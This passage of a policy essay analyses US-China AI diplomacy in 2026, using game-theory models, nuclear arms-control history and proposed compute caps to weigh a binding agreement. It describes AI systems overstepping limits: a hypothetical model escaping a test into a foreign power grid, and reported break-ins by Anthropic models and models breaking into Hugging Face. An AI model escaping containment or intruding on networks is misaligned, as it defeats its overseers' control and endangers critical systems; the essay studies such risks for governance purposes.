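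China's domestic rules are better evidence of what it is prepared to do. Since 2023 it has required developers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, so the government can evidently make companies wait. But these rules deal largely with political content, which makes them weak evidence of whether the government would stop a company from training a more capable model.

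### How each side reads the other

On 9 December, after reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead over China, Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning urged "relevant parties" not to seek "absolute advantage and technological monopoly". She also accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing trade secrets (Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026)). Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the leaders met in November, which gave Beijing another reason to think the United States mainly wants to stay ahead.

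Bessent said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Each government can plausibly see the other's safety proposals as selfish, since the country that is ahead in AI may want to keep its lead and the country that is behind may want time to catch up. An agreement to cap training at today's level would fit both motives, so neither government could be reassured by the text alone.

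The two countries even differ in their accounts of the same conversation. Trump wrote before the September talks that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also". But according to the Chinese account, Trump agreed that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. Stan reports that the White House had not published its own account by the following morning.

### From Geneva to Washington

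American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political, with no way to check compliance, and it left open how much an AI system could influence the decision.

If a warning system gave a president three possible responses and four minutes to choose, the president would still make the decision, but the software would have narrowed it. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. He considers human control over launches necessary but not enough, because the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or way to hold one another to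 account. He recommends a formal commitment to human control and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

The talks resumed in 2026 as part of trade diplomacy. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Combining AI with trade gives negotiators more to bargain with, since one side could offer lower tariffs in exchange for a concession on AI. But a dispute over tariffs or minerals could also interrupt the safety talks.

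Trump and Xi spoke for about 90 minutes on 24 September, during a three-day summit in Washington. Afterwards the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another AI dialogue in November, and China's foreign ministry said their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that experts considered these steps important, though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

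The governments use different names for the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed on the term, while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could cause trouble in a binding agreement, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers usually mean AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. A duty to report "super intelligence incidents" might cover every serious failure of a current model under the first meaning and none under the second.

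### The incident channel

The channel is meant to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. For example, if an American model escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for a state attack. A message explaining what had happened would give them another explanation to check before their government retaliated.

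But the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover, or what the recipient of an alert should do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical event could still look like an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

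Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes a more detailed agenda. The two countries would define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. A person on the Chinese side of the talks told Yuyuan Tantian that the governments had left specific issues for November because time was very short in September.

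Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust with China while the federal government moved more slowly. The state could compare testing rules with Chinese regulators, but the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

Even with clear rules, a government can only report what it knows. The channel could have carried early warning of Anthropic's break-ins, for example, only if the company had monitored its tests better and told Washington promptly. A government might also hesitate to tell its main rival about an incident that revealed a new capability.

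### The Shenzhen talks and the November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are weak enough.

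Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI security risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control.

Bessent described a more specific result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He says both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he also said humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which is a stricter rule. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the stricter rule, but a government could argue that the attack was too small to count as a major operation.

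It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their discussions there as the round. On 24 November, after the summit, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the next dialogue was due that month.

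Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is related, but an exchange would not require developers to do anything. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

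### How rivalry reduces safety

Mutual suspicion can make a race more dangerous even if nobody wants a disaster. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how this can happen, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

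Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and uses safety level s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader that wants to stay ahead must keep its safety level at or below Δ/e.

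With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A lead at least as large as the enmity allows full safety.

This result partly supports Washington's position, because a bigger lead lets the leader be more cautious. But American companies also race one another, so a national lead does not give any single company the same freedom. The leader in the model also always uses its advantage to be safer, while a real company might use it to build a more powerful product.

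Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut precautions. American and Chinese officials could reduce this problem by sharing testing methods without sharing their models' scores. Each side would still need a way to check whether the other was keeping to a limit.

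### A game between two governments

A simpler model shows how much confidence an agreement would require. Suppose each government decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain its developers or let them race. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs, with the American one first:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

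If China restrains its AI developers, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by restraining its own. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining them. The United States does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 from joint restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not solve it, because each side still gains by breaking the promise whatever the other does.

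Detection can change the result. Let d be the probability that the restrained side catches a lone racer in time to join the race, which gives each side a payoff of 2. The lone racer's expected payoff then falls from 5 to 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, and the restrained side's rises from 0 to 2d.

Let p be the probability that the other government restrains its developers. The expected payoffs are:

- for restraint, 4p + 2d(1 − p)
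- for racing, (5 − 3d)p + 2(1 − p)

Restraint pays at least as well when p(1 + d) ≥ 2(1 − d), which gives

p ≥ 2(1 − d)/(1 + d)

If the chance of detection, d, is below 1/3, the formula requires a probability above 1, so no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. At exactly 1/3, a government would have to be certain that the other side will show restraint. It would need to be two-thirds sure if the chance of detection is 50%, and only about one-tenth sure if it is 90%. Good monitoring can therefore replace most of the trust that Washington and Beijing lack.

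The result also depends on how dangerous leaders think AI is. If a government believes that it could lose control of its own systems by racing alone, it might value that outcome at 3 instead of 5. Restraint is then the better reply to restraint even without detection, though racing is still the better reply to racing. The same calculation gives p ≥ 2(1 − d)/(3 − d):

| Chance of catching a lone racer in time (d) | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 5 | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 3 |
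|---|---|---|
| 0 | No confidence is enough | 67% |
| 1/3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 10% |

Fear of AI makes a large difference when detection is poor and almost none when detection is very good. But both governments have to share the fear. Suppose there is no detection, and China values racing alone at 3 while the United States values it at 5. The United States will race whatever China does. China can predict this, so it races too and gets 2 instead of 0. This is a good reason to begin with a common definition of major risk, as Yuyuan Tantian suggests. Trump's dismissal of AI fears as a hoax makes that harder.

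### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are guesses, and the real ones would differ between the two countries. The United States has more compute and might value racing alone more highly, while China might expect less from a joint race that it could lose. In the game, each side is also equally likely to catch the other cheating, but developers' work may be easier to monitor in one country than in the other.

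In the model, detection never produces a false alarm. In practice, a government might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret training project and abandon an agreement that the other side was keeping. More sensitive monitoring could make such mistakes more common, unless the two sides had a way to discuss suspicious evidence before acting on it.

If both countries race, each might also end up with a payoff much lower than 2. If leaders thought a joint race would probably cause a catastrophe for everyone, they might prefer to let the other side win, even with a payoff of 0. Each government would then have a reason to hold back if it expected the other to race, but also a reason to look reckless so that the other would give way.

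Nor are governments the only players. Companies can lobby against restraint or move their work abroad, and other states may enter the race later.

Finally, the two governments choose only once in the game, but Trump and Xi had already met three times in 2026 and had a fourth meeting planned. Repetition lets each side start with a small risk and respond to what the other does. For example, if Beijing used the incident channel to report a Chinese model's embarrassing failure that Washington had not detected, American officials would have some evidence that China keeps its promises even when it could easily break them.

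## What nuclear arms control does and does not show about AI

The United States and the Soviet Union faced much the same problem over nuclear weapons that the United States and China now face over AI, since neither would hold back alone. They reached no agreement in 1946, but they agreed on a partial test ban in 1963 and in 1968 joined a treaty that has helped keep most other countries from building the bomb. This history is good evidence about how rivals bargain over inspection, but weaker evidence about AI, because anyone who holds a model can copy it, which isn't possible with plutonium.

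### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Only the United States had atomic bombs. The first detailed US plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came mainly from consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could run the same plants for electricity or for bombs. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors could then treat any such plant in national hands as a violation, whatever its purpose.

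President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the Commission, and Baruch changed it. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". He also insisted that the five permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto in atomic matters, so that none of them could protect a violator.

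The plan would have taken effect in stages:

1. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits.
2. It would take control of raw materials and dangerous plants, step by step.
3. Once the controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the remaining know-how.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this order a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and then walked away before giving up anything important. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the plan made the Soviets show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

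Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have disarmed before it could check whether other countries were complying. Each government wanted the other to take the main risk first.

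Baruch spent much of the talks on the veto, which probably mattered less than he thought. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. The Soviet position on inspection was also less rigid than it looked. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, though he wanted them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A Soviet veto in the Security Council would have blocked the plan, and it went no further.

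### What the failure suggests for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to stop it. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they had little reason to compromise. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

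Even friendlier leaders would have faced another obstacle, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb. Military planners knew so little about the programme that they had great difficulty choosing targets, and an inspection report would have helped them do so.

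A treaty on AI could face the same conflict. If China declared every large AI data centre, along with its chips and power supply, American officials could check a limit on training much more easily, but they would also know what to sabotage in a crisis. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that even records of when a company uses its chips could reveal how its experiments are going or how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

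Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States officially proposed to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening new technology can turn an idea that normally seems naive into government policy. But they also found that people supported international control for very different reasons. Baruch's team wanted it only on terms that required little sacrifice from the United States. Support for an AI treaty in principle is therefore a poor guide to the terms a government would accept.

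The consultants also relied too much on an untested technical fix. They hoped that "denaturing" uranium and plutonium, by mixing in other isotopes, would make the fuel hard to use in bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never worked as hoped. Negotiators on AI should be careful about relying on chips designed to report how they have been used, at least until independent experts with a state's resources have tried to defeat them.

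Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that one failed negotiation can support only limited conclusions, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The starting position for AI is also better in one important way. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so no step could require equal sacrifices from both sides. Today the United States and China both have frontier developers and could stop the largest training runs on the same day, although the United States would still give up more because it has far more compute.

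### Three inspections or seven

The test ban talks came much closer to success. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air or under water, but seismographs could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and the Soviets feared that the inspectors would be spies.

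The main dispute was over how many inspections to allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, while the United States suggested 20, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, after resuming testing. Late in 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, returned to two or three, believing he was accepting an American offer. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces this belief to an informal conversation, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets thought Dean had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted the figure was eight to ten. In February 1963 the United States came down to seven, and the two sides got no closer.

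Suppose seismographs record 100 suspicious tremors in a year, and inspectors visit either three or seven of them at random. If one tremor is a secret test, they would catch it 3% of the time with three visits and 7% with seven. If ten are secret tests, they would catch at least one about 27% of the time with three visits and about 53% with seven. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Seven visits would have made a series of secret tests much riskier than three would, but a single test could have gone undetected with either number.

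Daley points out that how much risk to accept was a political decision, which seismologists could not settle. By July 1963 Khrushchev would not allow any inspections. The negotiators left out underground tests, the only kind that needed on-site inspection, and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China continued to test above ground for years. It did little to slow the arms race. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that President John F. Kennedy won the support of American military leaders by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. Underground testing continued for three more decades. With the visible explosions gone, the public put less pressure on governments for a complete ban.

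An AI treaty could leave a similar gap. Governments could fairly easily check compliance with a ban on selling dangerous models to the public, since customers would notice a violation. They would find it much harder to check what a company does with an unreleased model on its own computers. If negotiators left out internal use to avoid inspections, the treaty would not cover the stage at which the break-ins of 2026 happened.

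Daley also warns of a loop that could make agreement harder. A country that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country then use this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better AI can make the loop worse, because a more powerful model can help an analyst infer more secrets from the same data. Daley suggests that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, and measure both what each method detects and what it reveals by accident.

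### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Its central bargain is in three articles:

- Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- Under Article IV, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can help others develop it promise to do so.
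- Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, because they had all exploded a nuclear device before its cut-off date of 1 January 1967. No other country can qualify. The promises are also uneven, because the ban on acquiring weapons applies as soon as a country joins, while the promise to pursue disarmament has no deadline and no inspectors.

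The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs a system of inspections called safeguards to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. A government declares how much nuclear material it has at each site and reports what comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether material is moved between visits.

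The IAEA sets its inspection goals in terms of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a country to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The Agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, before the country could turn it into a weapon. This is difficult at large plants, because a 1% measurement error at a plant that processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year amounts to 8 kilograms.

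Careful bookkeeping also cannot reveal material that a government never declared. Iraq was a party to the treaty and had accepted safeguards, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme there. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in countries that have accepted it.

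### The treaty's record

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Safeguards made secret programmes riskier, and the treaty gave each country some assurance about its neighbours. It does not deserve all the credit, because American allies such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the superpowers pressed governments that considered building a bomb. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) describes the treaty as central to preventing proliferation, with much less progress on disarmament.

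The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Most of the cuts came from decisions and treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all kept their weapons. Many countries without the bomb consider this a broken promise. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) already referred to the treaty's "fundamental discriminatory aspects", but credited it with containing the spread of the bomb.

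The complaint came up again at the treaty's review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Ireland, speaking for itself and five other countries, said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear states. But the main dispute was between the United States and Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Those attacks make the old Soviet worry about inspection harder to dismiss, though a country can also find sites to attack through its own intelligence.

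It was the third review conference in a row to fail, after 2015 and 2022. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a smaller agreement on improving the review process itself, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The treaty is still in force, and the parties plan the next review for 2031.

The limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals have lapsed. The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. At the New York conference, Russia and China urged the United States to consider a Russian proposal that both sides keep to the old limits for another year.

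### How many agreements have oversight

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers more than nuclear weapons. It uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to sort 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check compliance. At the highest of four levels, an independent body can verify what states do. Below that, states report on themselves, or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight at all.

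Independent verification has also become rare. States concluded 17 agreements that included it in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Wan and colleagues infer that verification requires rivals to trust each other at a time when both feel very vulnerable.

The count is useful but rough. The researchers produced the analysis at a two-day event in April 2026, and their categories are loose. They count the START treaties as independently verified, for example, although the Americans and Russians inspected each other without an outside body in charge. An agreement can also last without inspectors, as the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817 did. It limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, where each country could easily see what the other had. The 40% figure describes how governments wrote the agreements, so it doesn't show how often they broke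 them.

The count does show that governments often sign arms control agreements without any means of checking them. A treaty on frontier AI could easily lack verification too, especially if negotiators needed a text quickly.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

Several features that made nuclear safeguards possible apply only partly to AI:

| Feature | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
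| Scarcity | Making plutonium or enriched uranium takes special plants | Few firms can make advanced chips, but they have already sold millions |
| Visibility | A test shakes the ground; many reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide | Large data centres are easy to see, but their work is not |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity, medicine and research | Useful in most kinds of office, technical and scientific work |
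| Ownership | Governments built and controlled the early programmes | Private companies make nearly all leading models |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | A finished model can run anywhere with enough suitable chips |
| Speed of change | The amount needed for a bomb changes little | Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability |

The most serious difference is that AI models can be copied. IAEA accounting works because removing nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, leaves a store short by that amount. If someone steals a model's weights by copying them, the developer still has all of them, and an inspector who counts files will find nothing wrong. Nuclear-style safeguards could therefore keep track of chips, but not of finished models.

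Chips are in some ways easier to control than plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years. An AI chip loses most of its competitive value within several years, so a country that cannot buy new ones gradually falls behind. But compute is a less stable measure of danger than the amount of plutonium, since eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in three years as it is today. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about an eighth of that in three years, and a compute limit set today would then be much too high.

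AI differs from 1940s nuclear technology in its civilian value and ownership, and these differences affect the politics of a treaty more than the measurement of what it limits. In the 1940s the civilian benefits of atomic energy were mostly still in the future, and governments owned the programmes. A limit on frontier AI would immediately reduce private companies' revenue, and they would lobby against it. Inspectors would also enter buildings that contain commercial secrets, as they already do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

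Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference in military value. Once a country can strike back after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can more easily accept a limit. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a government may always fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage from its next model. They also list secrecy as a difference, because AI research was relatively open when they wrote in 2021. That difference has since narrowed, as the leading American companies now keep their best models' weights and many of their methods secret.

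### The argument over the analogy

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the comparison altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon to count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing email, and an inspector would see no change in it. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they then edited the section.

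They also expect China to cheat, and cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements. They argue that a democracy would keep its word while its rival gained ground. They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking machines, software and talent.

Their point about general use is right and is a good reason not to ban "AI" as such. But nuclear technology also has many uses, and the IAEA tries to control only certain materials and plants that a country needs for a bomb, not nuclear physics. Daley makes a similar case for limiting training compute, since monitors could notice a very large training run before the model is finished. Daley concedes that compute is a warning sign, not a measure of what a model can do, and that the rules would have to change as methods improve.

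Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also depends on keeping track of chips. They say compute is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they propose strict export controls on it and describe how badly the current ones leak. Their position is partly consistent, because the US government can restrict American suppliers without access to Chinese data centres. But export controls do nothing about accidents in American laboratories.

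Other defenders of regulation rely less on arms control. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because society held their makers to account, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A regulator can demand evidence that an aircraft is safe without limiting how many aircraft a country may own. This comparison fits AI's many civilian uses better than the comparison with nuclear weapons does, but it offers little help against a government that secretly trains a dangerous model for its armed forces.

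Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, was one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres when she said in September that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. She also thought the United States and China had to reach an agreement to protect humanity, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of an AFP report.

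Regulating AI like nuclear weapons could mean several different things. Rules modelled on the NPT would restrict only the countries without frontier developers, and would probably provoke the same complaint about inequality as the NPT. A plan like Baruch's would put the largest data centres under an international authority, which neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any sign of accepting. A deal like the 1963 test ban would stop the largest training runs in both countries but allow smaller, less visible work. It would need the least intrusive inspection, so it would probably be the easiest for the two governments to accept, but developers could keep improving their models in any way the treaty didn't cover.

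## What a binding agreement would limit

A treaty's effect on developers would depend on what it measured. Current proposals would limit training compute, the capabilities models show in tests, particular uses and behaviours, or the speed at which models improve. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it becomes a less reliable indicator of danger every year, so a workable treaty would probably also need capability tests.

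### A cap on training compute

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Their draft sorts new training runs by size:

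- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither.

The ban would start at training runs far smaller than today's largest. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, while inspectors tracked chips to make sure nobody was secretly training new ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

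Other proposals, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. One of them, by Tolga Bilge, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban anyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Some would count only the main training run, while others would also count later refinement and the compute a model uses to answer questions.

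A high compute threshold could miss frontier models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released this year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. A treaty that set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law, would not have stopped them.

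### How better methods erode the cap

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, because researchers find better training methods and data. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would slip out of the draft's controls within five years:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
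|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | At the cap |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | None |

By the fifth year, a single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do the job in about seven weeks.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln 100 / ln r years to drop from the cap to the monitored level, which is 100 times lower. That is 4.2 years when r is 3 and 11.4 years when r is 1.5. One good idea can shorten the time. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about 1.8 years of ordinary progress.

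Governments could lower the cap threefold every year, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research too. It would ban work that leads towards superintelligence or helps developers evade inspection, with exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. In the monitored range, developers could use only approved training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check for it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

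The draft controls how developers train models but does much less to control how people run them, a weakness that has grown since 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe, governments must also control its use, which would require more invasive measures. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July did not cause a catastrophe, but a cap on new training would leave them in use.

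### The cruisers that the naval treaty left out

Rivals have limited one kind of weapon and then competed in another. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a navy could have. The five navies soon began building cruisers up to the size limit.

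The treaty limited battleships as intended. The navies scrapped dozens of old and unfinished ones and built very few new ones for more than a decade, which saved a great deal of money. But a conference on cruisers failed in 1927, and the United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on cruiser limits until 1930, eight years after the treaty.

If an AI treaty capped only the main training run, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as the naval powers turned to cruisers. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Negotiators would have much less time to close this gap than the eight years the naval powers had, because threefold annual progress over that period would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 6,600. A treaty would need a technical body that could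 change the limits within months, without a new conference.

### Tests of what a model can do

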